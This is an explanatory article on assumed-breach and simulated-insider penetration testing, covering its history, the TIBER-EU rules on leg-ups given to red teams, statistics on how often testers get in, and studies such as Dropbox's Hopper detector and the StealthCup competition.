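# Assumed-breach and simulated-insider methods in penetration testing

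## What does it mean to start a security test from inside?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's computer systems. The organisation pays people to break in so that it can find its weaknesses before a thief uses them. Many tests start from inside. The organisation gives the testers a working account, a computer on the internal network or knowledge that only staff have, and they attack from there. This skips the step of finding a way in from the internet, which is much of the work in the kind of test most people picture.

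A tester who starts inside may be imitating an outsider who has already got in or an employee who has legitimate access. Security firms often use the same words for both. The difference matters most when the feared thief is an employee whom an adversary has recruited or threatened, as in some accounts of how someone might steal an AI system's model weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model).

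### Who takes part, and how an attack runs

A red team is a group of testers who imitate a particular adversary, usually without the knowledge of the defenders, or blue team, who detect and respond to attacks. An ordinary penetration tester looks for weaknesses, while a red team also tests whether the defenders notice the attack and how they respond.

A few people in the organisation have to know about the test. They form the control team (white team in older documents), which steers the test and can grant the testers help, known as a leg-up, when a scenario gets stuck. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes overt tests, which the IT staff know about, from covert ones, which only upper management has approved. For covert tests, some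 organisations appoint a trusted third party with a similar role to the control team, who makes sure that the defenders check whether an attack is real before they launch measures against it. Covert testing costs more and takes longer, because the testers must slow down to stay unnoticed, and it finds fewer weaknesses. But it gives a better picture of everyday security, because the administrators are not on the alert.

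The stages of an attack can be remembered as in, through and out. "In" is initial access. An outsider sends a deceptive email, exploits a flaw in a web server or uses a stolen password to gain a foothold, a first position inside the network. "Through" covers gaining more privileges and moving from system to system until the attacker reaches the target. In a test, the target is often a flag, something the two sides agreed on beforehand, whose capture shows that the attack succeeded. "Out" is exfiltration, taking the data away.

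John Walton, a security manager for Microsoft's Office 365, described his red team's routine in much the same order in iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*. The team finds and exploits a way in, plants backdoors, gathers as many passwords as it can and uses them to move around. Then it takes data, but only Microsoft's own or fake data, never a customer's. A test that starts inside skips only the first step, finding and exploiting a way in.

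### One laptop, two tests

In an assumed-breach test, the organisation gives the testers initial access, and they find out what an outsider who had already got in could do with it. In a simulated-insider test, a tester has an employee's legitimate access and knowledge, and acts as a thief or saboteur would.

Suppose a software company gives a tester a standard developer's laptop and account, and the target is the source code of an unreleased product. In an assumed-breach test, the tester plays a stranger who has taken over the laptop, perhaps because its owner opened a malicious attachment. The stranger doesn't know where the code is, what the account can open, or which actions would look odd coming from this developer, so they have to explore, which leaves traces. The company learns whether its defenders notice those traces, and how far the intruder gets if they don't.

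In the second test, the tester plays the developer, who knows the code repository by name, has had permission to read it for two years, and copies it during working hours without having to break in. The company learns how much one trusted person can take without violating any access rules, and whether the copying stands out from a normal day's work. The company could do well on the first test and badly on this one, because alarms that catch an intruder exploring the network are of little use against an insider who doesn't need to explore.

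Testing firms do use one set-up to simulate both insiders and outsiders. Lang (2024), in *Assumed Breach*, lists seven scenarios that the firm TrustedSec offers under that name and marks which threats each one covers. For the software development scenario, the client supplies a laptop with the standard developer build and an account with developer privileges. Lang counts this scenario as covering both a disgruntled worker and the abuse of stolen credentials. Six of the seven scenarios cover the disgruntled worker, and each of those six also covers some kind of outsider, such as a thief who has stolen a laptop or an intruder who has walked into the building. Sharing a set-up is efficient, but the tester still has to decide whom to imitate, because an outsider would behave differently from an employee.

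Both methods differ from the ordinary internal penetration test, in which the testers do not imitate a particular attacker. As Lang describes it, the testing firm usually ships a small computer to the client, who connects it to the internal network. The testers log in to it remotely and look for as many weaknesses on as many systems as they can in the time available. Lang thinks the nearest real threat is a physical intrusion, but the test resembles one only loosely because it aims for broad coverage, to give the client a list of things to fix. Lang's assumed-breach tests follow a scenario with one starting point and one or two targets. Lang does not treat the older kind of test as inferior, and says many companies have made a lot of progress simply by fixing what their penetration tests found.

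Where a test starts does not determine whether the testers hide. Two of Lang's scenarios begin from much the same foothold, an employee's computer under the testers' control. In the first, the client's security software is set to allow the testers' tools, so that the testers can concentrate on what happens afterwards. This takes at least two weeks. In the second, the testers move stealthily and use tools built to evade that software, which takes at least three weeks.

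### From shared computers to "assume breach"

Some of the earliest documented penetration tests started inside, though nobody described them that way. In the 1960s and 1970s, many people had accounts on one large, shared computer. Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, recalls that in the mid-1960s any user who could run a program on such a machine could take it over. Accounts were easy to get, so the owners worried about whether the machine could isolate users from one another.

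Multics, an operating system that Van Vleck helped to write, was an attempt to do that properly. The US Air Force wanted to use it to handle Secret and Top Secret material on one computer in the Pentagon, and set a team to attack it first. Karger and Schell report on that work, which ran from March 1972 to June 1973, in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They tried to follow the "ground rules under which a real agent would operate", which meant taking or altering sensitive data without the system's staff noticing. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), a commentary published with a reprint of the evaluation, Karger and Schell explain that they had foreign spies in mind, whom they expected to be the first professional attackers.

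The team rehearsed each attack on an Air Force machine and then carried it out on the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Working as remote users, they found flaws that let them change the identity the computer had recorded for them and pose as any user, including the administrator. They accessed the password file, reset the dates that would have revealed tampering with files, and left a back door in the system's own software. The work took about 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time. When one failed attempt crashed the machine, the maintenance staff, who did not know about the test, blamed a disk error. Van Vleck, who had written the code that stored the passwords, remembers the team handing him his own password on a slip of paper.

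Karger and Schell set aside the question of how a spy would get a first password, treating it as a matter of physical security. In today's terms, they assumed the breach. But they also gave their imaginary spy much of an insider's knowledge. The attacks required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience as a Multics programmer, plus the system's program listings, which were public. The flaws worked equally well whether the spy had stolen an account or held one legitimately.

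*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, states the testers' starting position more explicitly. Twelve students in a graduate class at the University of Michigan attacked the university's main computer with the computing centre's permission. They took the position of a "knowledgeable and generally authorized but non-privileged user", and ruled out physical entry and deceiving people. The centre gave them the operating system's internal documentation and code, because the system was supposed to withstand users who had both. The machine had about 25,000 accounts, so ordinary access was common. From that starting point, the students gained complete control of the system. One flaw let a user make the system's own routines overwrite a protected area of memory that held the record of the user's permissions.

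By September 2008, official guidance covered the choice of starting point. Scarfone and colleagues divide tests into external and internal, and have the internal tester play "a trusted insider or an attacker who has penetrated the perimeter defenses". The guide uses one set-up for both roles, which this section treats separately. Testers normally get a general user's access and the information such a user would have, then try to gain administrator privileges. This suits the intruder better than the insider, who may already have all the access needed for a theft. If the same people are to run both tests, the guide puts the external one first so that they do not attack from outside with information no outsider would have.

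The phrase "assume breach" has a different history and at first had little to do with where testers begin. In December 2010, during the uproar over WikiLeaks' release of American diplomatic cables, Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency told a security forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. Rash (2010) wrote in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that this idea was not new, since good security had always been designed in layers with the expectation that some would fail.

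Microsoft turned the idea into a named strategy. Its post *Red Teaming* (11 November 2014), which announced a white paper on the subject, refers to an "Assume Breach strategy" and adds that the practices behind it had been in place for many years. In *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, Shinder (2016) tells customers that a breach may already have happened unnoticed, so an organisation should consider moving some of its effort from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to them. Microsoft's documentation calls assume breach "a mindset that guides security investments, design decisions, and operational security practices".

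An organisation can adopt this mindset without giving testers an account. Walton told iTnews that Microsoft's red team looked for its own way in. An assumed-breach test goes further by starting from the premise that a breach has already happened.

### What the terms mean in 2025 and 2026

Practitioners agree on little about assumed breach beyond where the test starts. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), from a firm that sells such tests, complains that vendors apply "red team" to ordinary penetration tests, full imitations of an adversary and relabelled compliance checks. SpecterOps uses the assumed-breach method in both penetration tests and red team engagements, but a red team tries to evade detection and the defenders do not know it is there. SpecterOps therefore treats assumed breach as a starting point that several kinds of test can share, whereas Lang treats it as a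 kind of test distinct from a penetration test. A client who asked each firm for "a penetration test" could reasonably expect two different things.

Sources also differ on whether the simulated attacker can be an insider. SpecterOps writes only of attackers who get in. Lang includes disgruntled workers, although he defines an assumed-breach test as one where the attacker gains access through some kind of compromise, which a worker with a valid account does not need. SANS, a security training organisation, covers both cases in an undated webcast description, where a tester working as an authorised user represents "a compromised system or a rogue trusted insider". Bishop Fox's *Internal Network Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a single service to test defences against both insiders and attackers who have gained access. The testing firm Cobalt goes furthest in combining the two. It defines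 an internal penetration test as a simulation of insider attacks that measures resistance to "actors who have already bypassed your perimeter", although an employee does not need to bypass it.

Most of these are sales pages, so they are evidence of how firms use the terms, not of how well the tests work. Clients will see the same terms when they order a test. A client can tell from "internal" or "assumed breach" in a contract where the testers will start, but has to agree with them before the test begins whether they will act like strangers or colleagues.

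## What are the testers given, and who decides?

European financial regulators have detailed rules on what an organisation may give its testers, when it may do so and who must agree. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes them in the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red teaming. In a TIBER test, a red team attacks a bank's live systems, imitating the adversaries most likely to target that bank. Any firm can volunteer for a test, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes these tests compulsory for the firms that matter most to the financial system. Significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

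*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the binding details and closely follows the TIBER method. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks and covers at least three scenarios. An outside firm, the threat intelligence provider, researches who would attack the bank and how. Test managers from the supervising authority oversee the control team's work.

The fullest treatment of leg-ups is *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. TIBER-NO is the Norwegian version of the scheme. The bank's web page *TIBER Framework and Guides* lists the guidance among the documents it sends out on request, so testers may now be using a later version than the one from May 2023.

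### Why testers need help

Norges Bank cites three reasons for giving testers a leg-up: real attackers have more time than testers, have more resources, and ignore ethical limits. A foreign intelligence service, for example, does not have to finish within a 12-week contract.

The security firm mnemonic, which carries out these tests, estimates in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that an advanced group has six months to two years for an attack, while a red team has four to six weeks per scenario. Because the testers have less time, the control team may tell them where a system is, even though they could eventually have found it themselves.

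Attackers can also buy what they lack. Suppose the testers copy a password hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password. Recovering the password may take a lot of computing power, which a criminal group can rent but a testing firm often can't. The control team can then supply the password if it believes an attacker could have cracked the hash.

Ethical limits stop testers from using some methods that would work. Norges Bank gives the example of setting off a fire alarm to empty a building before walking in. The limits also make phishing (emails that trick staff into opening a file or giving away a password) less effective. According to mnemonic, real attackers used COVID-19 as a pretext, but testers cannot use a story about a death to speed up their phishing.

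mnemonic adds risk as a fourth reason. Testers could sometimes take over an account by resetting its password, but on a bank's live systems that might do real damage. As a last resort, the control team can give them the existing password instead.

All of these reasons imply that a leg-up is fair when the real attacker could have got the same thing without help. The ECB states this standard outright for information given to the threat intelligence provider. The rule is sensible, but somebody has to guess what the attacker could have done. One of Norges Bank's sample leg-ups lets the testers run commands on a system from outside, on the assumption that a determined attacker would eventually find or buy an unknown flaw that allowed it. Nobody can check that assumption during a 12-week test, though it is probably right for a state intelligence service and may be wrong for a small gang.

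### What the control team can give

Norges Bank sorts leg-ups into information about systems, access to systems or accounts, and assistance with tasks that the testers cannot easily do themselves. It prefers information to access, because information helps the testers least. Its *TIBER-NO Operational Guide* (2025) recommends "as little help as feasible".

The smallest form of help the control team can give the testers is information. The team can tell them which software and versions the bank uses, so that they can adapt their tools. It can also name the security products they will have to evade, or point out the interesting machines on a network too large to search in the time available.

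An ordinary employee's account, with low privileges, helps the testers much more. If the bank's outer defences hold, the account moves the test from the "in" stage to the "through" stage. A high-privilege account, such as an administrator's, is for testers who have a foothold but fail to gain more rights from it. Some scenarios need one from the start, such as Norges Bank's example of an attack through a supplier. If the control team cannot create a new privileged account without attracting attention, it can lend the testers an existing one.

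The control team can also hand over equipment. A standard staff laptop gives the testers much the same access as an employee. A locked laptop sent by post simulates a stolen one, which the testers must first get into. The control team can also plug an implant into the network, a small device with its own mobile or Bluetooth connection that lets the testers work from outside.

Some access leg-ups only improve access the testers already have. Testers who control a computer inside the bank may have to send their traffic through it very slowly to avoid setting off an alarm. The control team can then run the testers' software on a second, similar machine with a better connection. Norges Bank allows this only if the second machine gives the testers no access they couldn't have obtained from the first.

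Ranking leg-ups by type is only a rough guide to how much they help. Norges Bank counts the password behind a cracked hash as information, the lightest type, although it may open a powerful account. This classification makes more sense given that the testers had to break into a system to copy the hash. mnemonic treats a password supplied without that work as access, and wants a strong argument before anyone grants it.

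mnemonic also puts assistance ahead of access, and an example from one of its own tests shows why. Its testers controlled a Windows server to which certain powerful administrators occasionally logged in. They planned to steal one administrator's Kerberos ticket, a temporary digital pass that Windows issues at login, but could not wait for that person to turn up. The control team found another administrator with exactly the same group memberships and had them log in. The testers then had to steal the ticket and use it, which left the traces that a real theft would leave. Had they simply received a password, the defenders would have lost a chance to catch them.

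### Helpers on the inside

An administrator who logs in on request is knowingly helping the testers. Norges Bank describes two other leg-ups that involve this kind of help from someone inside the bank.

Norges Bank lets testers use an "accomplice clicker", a member of the control team who deliberately runs the testers' file on a computer connected to the internal network, as a deceived employee might. This saves the testers from sending phishing emails until somebody gives in, but it doesn't guarantee them access, because security software may still stop the file. Norges Bank allows it only after repeated phishing attempts have failed because staff didn't cooperate. If the attempts failed because the software blocked the file, using a clicker would be unfair, since the defence worked.

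The other is the planted device, which Norges Bank says compensates for the red team "not having recruited an Insider for the task". This is the clearest case in these rules of a leg-up that replaces a recruited employee. A real adversary might pay a cleaner or a technician to plug in the device. The testers cannot bribe the bank's staff, so the control team has the device plugged in for them.

The conditions for these two leg-ups affect what the bank learns. Before using the clicker, the testers must try real phishing on employees, so the bank learns something about how its staff react. The planted device requires only that the scenario not be feasible within the testers' ethical limits or resources. Nobody tries to recruit an employee first, so the test does not show whether one would have agreed, refused or reported the approach. It does show whether the defenders notice a strange device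 on the network, and what an attacker could do with it.

Norges Bank's example also covers only one thing a recruited employee could do, which is plant the device. Such a person might also explain how the payment system works, lend out their account or go on helping for months. The control team could represent some of that with other leg-ups, such as system details and a working account.

In what Norges Bank calls advanced scenarios, creating an account may mean hiring a member of the red team. This tests how well the bank handles a hostile recruit, rather than a hostile colleague it has trusted for ten years. The ECB lists placing people inside an organisation under false pretences among the activities that need legal review beforehand.

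An employee who helps the testers takes some risk. In April 2026, Norges Bank added an item to its *TIBER-NO Risk Management Guidance* (2026) warning that colleagues may suspect a participating employee of being an insider threat. The guidance advises banks to have a routine for this and always to inform the employee's manager. Telling the manager is fair to the employee, but it means one more person knows about a test that is supposed to stay secret.

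### What the control team must not give

The control team is not allowed to switch off security controls because, according to Norges Bank, the test would then no longer reflect the tested bank's real capabilities and the results would be invalid. But if the bank's security software keeps stopping the testers' tools, the control team may tell the testers the software's name and version, which an attacker could learn with enough time or money.

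This separates TIBER tests from some commercial assumed-breach tests, such as the TrustedSec scenario in which the client's software allows the testers' tools. Allowing the tools is reasonable if the client wants to know what an attacker could reach after getting past the software, but a TIBER test is also supposed to show whether the software works.

The control team is not allowed to give the testers the final flag, because there would be nothing left to learn. It can supply intermediate flags, which are agreed targets along the way. If one of these is a particular set of credentials, for example, the control team can provide it and the testers continue from there.

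Norges Bank is also wary of giving testers accounts that control critical systems, because a mistake could interrupt the bank's business. The control team can still grant such an account if it knows the system well enough to keep the test under control, and it can bring in a specialist if it doesn't.

### Who has to agree, and what they write down

The control team starts preparing accounts and computers for leg-ups while the threat intelligence provider is still working on the scenarios. It starts this early, with advice from the testers, because a brand-new account can reveal the test. The testers then write a test plan. In the *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the ECB asks them to state what each foreseen leg-up involves, who will grant it, and the deadline and procedure for granting it. Both the control team and the supervising authority must approve the plan before the attack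 starts.

Once testing has started, the testers report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week. If they miss the deadline for a milestone, the control team gives them the leg-up planned for that point. They can also ask for unplanned help, but the European Commission requires the control team and the test managers to agree to it. Norges Bank wants both to approve each leg-up before the testers receive it.

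The Commission defines a leg-up as help for testers who cannot advance on their own, "where no other reasonable alternative exists". It accepts a shortage of time or resources as grounds, and testers are nearly always short of time in a 12-week test, so the condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Norges Bank is more lenient, saying that a time-saving leg-up need not be strictly necessary as long as the tested bank will learn more with it than without it.

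In practice, much depends on the testers making an honest attempt before asking for help. mnemonic's team asked the control team for the addresses of a little-known custom application, and later found that it could have assembled most of the information itself. But it had searched before asking, so that the defenders had a fair chance to notice. mnemonic's condition for this leg-up was a full week of searching without success.

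The most generous leg-up that mnemonic describes took longer to justify. It was a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. The group that the testers were imitating usually breaks into a server and installs one. The bank had only a few suitable servers facing the internet, and the testers spent weeks trying to break into them without success. The control team first gave them some file paths, which didn't help. The testers then asked the team to install a web shell for them. The authority agreed, and they completed the whole scenario from there. mnemonic admits that this made the test somewhat less realistic, but argues that the bank learned far more than it would have from further weeks of looking for an unlikely flaw.

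Norges Bank writes that testers will likely need leg-ups, and the Commission refers to occasional assistance, but neither gives a rate. mnemonic recalls asking for information "numerous times" in one test.

Norges Bank requires a record of each leg-up's code, description, type and reason, what it compensates for, any condition for its release, the date of the request and the time of activation. Each leg-up should belong to only one scenario. Otherwise, an account granted for one simulated attacker could help another who was supposed to get in without it.

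The Commission requires leg-ups to appear in the test plan, in the testers' report, which is due within four weeks of the end of the attack, and in the summary that goes to the authority. It does not require them in the attestation, the certificate that the authority issues at the end. The attestation must give the dates of the test, the business functions it covered and the number of days of active testing. Someone who sees only the attestation may therefore not know whether the testers broke in or were let in. This matters more if the reader forgets that, according to the ECB, the test has no "pass or fail" result.

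If a test cannot continue in any other way, for example because the defenders have discovered it beyond doubt, the control team can use purple teaming with the authority's approval. The testers and defenders then carry on together. The defenders might catch the testers and then release them to continue. The Commission treats purple teaming as a last resort because it gives up the secrecy that a leg-up preserves.

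### One scenario, step by step

In this invented scenario, a criminal group wants to alter payments at a bank. The first two leg-ups in the table, with their conditions, come from Norges Bank's examples, and the other three from mnemonic's.

| Step | Obstacle | Leg-up | What it compensates for | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In: run a file on an employee's computer | Nobody opens the attachment | A member of the control team knowingly runs the file | The attacker's patience and freedom to use crueller lures | Repeated phishing has failed because staff did not respond, not because software blocked the file |
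| Through: use attack tools unnoticed | Security software keeps stopping them | The name and version of the software | Knowledge that an attacker could gain with time or money | The testers have tried repeatedly to evade the software and failed |
| Through: gain an administrator's rights | The right administrator rarely logs in | Another administrator with the same rights logs in to a computer that the testers control | Time spent waiting | The testers have shown that they can steal the ticket of a logged-in user |
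| Out: find the payment system | The network is too large to search in time | The addresses and names of the machines | Time spent searching | A full week of searching has produced nothing |
| Out: act on the payment system | A mistake could stop real payments | A specialist from the control team guides the testers | The attacker's indifference to damage | The control team judges it too risky for the testers to work alone |

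Every leg-up in the table leaves the testers something difficult to do. The file may still fail to run, and the software may still catch testers who know its name. They also have to steal the administrator's ticket themselves.

The testers might need none of these leg-ups, or all five. If they needed all five, the bank would learn how its defences performed between one leg-up and the next, and that an attacker who could get past the five obstacles without help could complete the rest of the route. It could not conclude that the criminal group would have reached its payments within 12 weeks.

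### Help on the first day and help after a failure

An organisation can give the testers a leg-up on the first day or hold it back until they are stuck. A leg-up in the plan can be either kind. The accomplice clicker in the table, for example, is planned from the start, but the testers use it only if no employee opens their attachment.

The ECB calls a test "grey box" if the organisation gives the testers information about its people, processes and systems in advance. It says that the more relevant information organisations provide, the more they gain from a test. The ECB is behind the scheme and offers no figures to support this claim, but it is plausible for banks, whose most important systems are often hard to study from outside. Norges Bank says the control team may also withhold information to see what the testers can discover.

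If the testers start with a laptop and an account, they can spend the whole period on the later stages of the attack, but the bank learns nothing about how hard it is to obtain either one.

Suppose the bank holds the same laptop back and the testers spend two weeks trying to get in without it, which is the condition mnemonic set for its web shell. If they fail, the bank still learns that skilled attackers using permitted methods did not get in during those two weeks. That is useful, though it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do in two years. The failed attempt also uses up between a third and a half of the four to six weeks available for each scenario.

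The failure's meaning for the bank depends on its cause. According to the ECB, testers may be stuck because they have run out of time, because they don't understand the business well enough, or because the organisation has protected itself successfully. Only the last reflects well on the defences. A report that listed only "laptop granted in week three" would not show which reason applied, so readers need the recorded reason and release condition to interpret the result.

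A deadline for giving testers a leg-up lets the bank being tested decide in advance how long they will spend trying to get in. In *TIBER-NO Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2026), Norges Bank recommends a fixed deadline for time-saving leg-ups. It also observes that tests often focus too much on the outer defences, which tend to be fairly good, and too little on what happens once an attacker is inside. An early deadline corrects for this, but it also makes a failure to get in a weaker finding, since the testers had less time to try.

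In an insider scenario, it makes more sense to give testers an account at the start than to wait for them to fail to break in. An employee already has an account, and a failed phishing campaign doesn't show what that employee could steal. Norges Bank therefore wants the account ready well before such a test starts. RAND, an American research institute, calls for the same kind of access when it asks AI developers to give testers employees' credentials.

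Norges Bank writes that an access leg-up usually moves a test towards "a more insider scenario", which somewhat blurs the distinction between intruder and insider. If testers receive an employee's account in week three because their phishing failed, they are still playing the outsider who sent the emails.

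## What does skipping initial access gain?

A test that starts inside the network always gives the organisation some evidence about the later stages of an attack, while one that starts outside does so only if the testers get in. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, a paper on AI systems as penetration testers, Happe and Cito (2025) describe the usual reasoning behind assumed-breach tests, which is that an attacker will eventually reach the internal network, so it is more efficient to test what the attacker does next.

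### Two chances multiplied

An attacker who starts outside has to get in and then reach the target. The chance of doing both is the chance of entry times the chance of success given entry:

P(success) = P(entry) × P(success | entry)

If an attacker gets in one time in five and reaches the target half of those times, the whole attack succeeds one time in ten.

A full-chain test, which runs from the outside to the target, measures the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of reaching the target once inside. If the testers fail to get in, the organisation learns something about the first chance but nothing about the second. Two companies that both keep their testers out would have test results that look the same, even if one has strict internal controls and the other lets anybody with an account read everything.

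As an illustration, if testers have a 20% chance of getting into a company on each full-chain test, they will get in twice on average over ten tests. The chance that they never get in is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the chance that they get in exactly once is about 27%. So the company has more than a one-in-three chance of paying for ten tests and having its inner defences tested only once or not at all.

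If the inner defences hold every time the testers reach them, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. If an attacker's true success rate past entry is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For two trials, the bound is about 78%, because an attacker who succeeds 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. For ten trials, it is about 26%.

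| Trials past entry, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate past entry | Full-chain tests needed on average, with a 20% chance of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 |
| 2 | 78% | 10 |
| 5 | 45% | 25 |
| 10 | 26% | 50 |
| 20 | 14% | 100 |
| 59 | 5% | 295 |

Ten assumed-breach tests give the company ten trials of the attack after entry. If the chance of entry were 20%, it would need about 50 full-chain tests to get as many. If all ten trials failed and the company knew that chance, it could multiply the 20% by the 26% upper limit on success after entry, and put the success rate of the whole attack at no more than about 5%. Ten failed full-chain tests would only put it below 26%.

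Hardly any organisation runs ten such tests. A large European bank running the legal minimum of one test every three years, with three scenarios each time, would take nine years to complete ten scenarios, and by then its network would be different. A run of good results from inside is therefore weak evidence that the defences are strong. Bad results are much easier to interpret, because if the testers reach the target even once, the company knows that a route exists and can close it.

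The bounds in the table assume that the trials are independent, but ten tests by the same team with the same tools on an unchanged network are closer to one test repeated ten times. They also assume that the foothold is typical of those that real intruders obtain, which is open to doubt. The bounds also apply only to attackers about as good as the testers. In *Cyber Assessments*, part of its report for fiscal year 2019, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) describes a widening gap between the military's red teams and the attackers that foreign states employ. It warns that tests without a fully representative attacker may create a "false sense of confidence".

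### How often testers get in

The gain from skipping initial access depends on how hard it is to get in. If testers got in nine times out of ten, ten full-chain tests would already test the inner defences about nine times, and granting a foothold would save little except time.

Official figures describe how testers get in better than they describe how often testers succeed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) summarises 143 assessments that it and the Coast Guard carried out in fiscal year 2023. The testers looked for the easiest way into the networks of government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. Valid accounts were the most common way in, at 41% of successful entries, followed by phishing. These accounts include administrator accounts with default or stolen passwords and former employees' accounts that nobody had removed.

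CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), the companion breakdown, labels these percentages "success rate". But the figures for initial access add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the successful entries and leave out the cases in which nobody got in. If the smallest share, 0.31%, stands for a single entry, there were about 325 entries, an average of more than two per assessment. Some of the 143 organisations may still have kept the testers out altogether.

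Figures for earlier years have the same problem. According to Dark Reading's *CISA Analysis Reveals Successful Attack Techniques of FY 2020*, phishing links gave testers initial access in 49% of that year's assessments. This figure may also be a share of successful entries, mislabelled as a share of all assessments. If the label is correct, testers got into at least 49% of the organisations, far above the 20% in the example. For fiscal year 2022, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported 54% for valid accounts and about a third for phishing links.

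The figures are more useful for choosing a foothold. In both 2022 and 2023, the most common successful entry gave the testers a working account, which is also what testers receive on the first day of many assumed-breach tests. Planted devices are a rare way in, with added hardware accounting for 0.31% of entries in 2023.

CISA also reports that in 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments, the testers cracked password hashes to get into domain administrator accounts, which control a whole Windows network. For organisations like these, the second factor in the formula was probably large.

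Military tests show that a system can resist remote attackers but not people with physical access. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers tests of weapon systems under development from 2012 to 2017. It distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A remote user has neither an account nor physical access. A "near-sider" has physical access but no account, like a visitor touring a Navy ship, and an insider has both. One of the weapon systems kept out remote users satisfactorily, but not near-siders or insiders, so testers who had only tried remote attacks would have reported that it was secure.

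GAO found that once testers had initial access to a weapon system, they could often move through it and raise their privileges until they controlled some or all of it. One team of two needed an hour to get in and a day to take full control. Another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. The defenders often didn't notice. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected despite being deliberately noisy. In one system, the intrusion alarm responded to the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

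A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time testers take to get in is not a useful measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months or years trying. For example, if each attempt has a 20% chance of getting in and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of getting in at least once. The attacker's overall chance of achieving their goal is then close to their chance of achieving it once inside.

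DOT&E similarly concluded in fiscal year 2022 that years of its own assessments had confirmed the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. That assumption is the basis of "zero trust", a network design in which users must prove their right to each resource even when already inside.

However, DOT&E reports that its red teams have difficulty degrading critical missions when well-trained staff actively defend a network that uses zero-trust concepts. An attacker's chance of success once inside therefore seems to vary a lot between organisations, and an organisation can't measure it by testing the perimeter.

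### Dropbox: one volunteer's laptop and 326 simulations

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for detecting lateral movement, an intruder's progress from one internal machine to the next. The researchers had 15 months of records from the file-storage company Dropbox, covering 784 million successful logins and involving 634 accounts and 2,327 machines. But Dropbox's security products, audits and in-house tools had never found a real case of lateral movement, so the researchers needed attacks that started inside.

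In one live test of Hopper, a system that ranks series of logins by how suspicious they are, Dropbox's red team picked a laptop at random from those of employees who had volunteered, and treated it as compromised. From there, the team found more powerful credentials and used them to reach a domain controller, one of the servers that manage accounts and passwords for the network. The researchers asked only that the team move between machines by logging in, and they did not look at the data until they had finished designing Hopper. Hopper ranked the attack as the most suspicious series of logins that day and the 45th most suspicious that month.

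The other 326 attacks were synthetic. The researchers chose 50 employees at random as starting points and wrote a simulator that added an intruder's logins to the real records. The simulated intruders varied in their goals and in how carefully they tried to blend in. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, and raised about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier detector would have raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number.

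Almost all the evidence for the detection rate comes from the simulations. By the formula used earlier, catching the only live attack rules out only detection rates below 5%. The simulations are still informative because they start from a variety of points, which a single red team exercise can't do.

The simulations also show how much an intruder's reach depends on the foothold. From 40 of the 50 employees' machines, a simulated intruder with no need for stealth could reach a high-value server. If the intruder used only connections that legitimate users had made before, the number fell to 13. These numbers probably overstate what an attacker could do, since the simulator assumed that an intruder could steal the credentials of anyone who had recently used a machine along the way. But a test that began from one of the other ten machines might have made Dropbox's network seem more secure than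 it was.

Nine of Hopper's 18 misses came from errors in the company's records, such as a machine listed under the wrong owner. The other nine were stealthy attacks in which every login followed a route that the account's legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days.

Hopper looks for someone who switches to another person's credentials and then reaches a machine that the original user has not been using. It ignores login sequences in which people use only their own accounts. This makes sense for catching intruders, who usually need more access than their first victim had. But the developer in the earlier example, who copies source code with an account that is allowed to read it, would never trigger an alert. The 94.5% figure therefore applies to the assumed-breach test but not the simulated-insider test, even if both begin with the same laptop.

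### Twelve teams with the same foothold

An organiser who gives several teams the same foothold can also compare them. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 52 people in 12 teams, nine from security companies and three from academia, attacked identical copies of a company network. Each team started from a computer in the office part of the network, with testing tools but no privileged passwords. According to the researchers, this computer could represent a contractor's laptop, a phishing victim's machine or an insider's device.

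For the first target, teams had to create an administrator account for the office network. The second target was much deeper, in a separate industrial network, where they had to push a simulated water-pump controller into an unsafe state. Four intrusion detection products monitored the teams for signs of an attack. Teams lost points for every alert, with bigger penalties for more serious ones.

Eight of the 12 teams reached the first target. Only one reached the second without help, and two others got as far as the industrial network. Late in the day, the organisers gave two teams credentials for that network, much as a control team grants a leg-up. One of those teams reached the controller 20 minutes later.

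If the teams had needed to break in first, with the 20% chance from the example, on average two or three would have got inside and one or two would have reached the first target. The chance of any team reaching the controller unaided would have been about one in five, so the organisers would probably have learned very little about the industrial network's defences.

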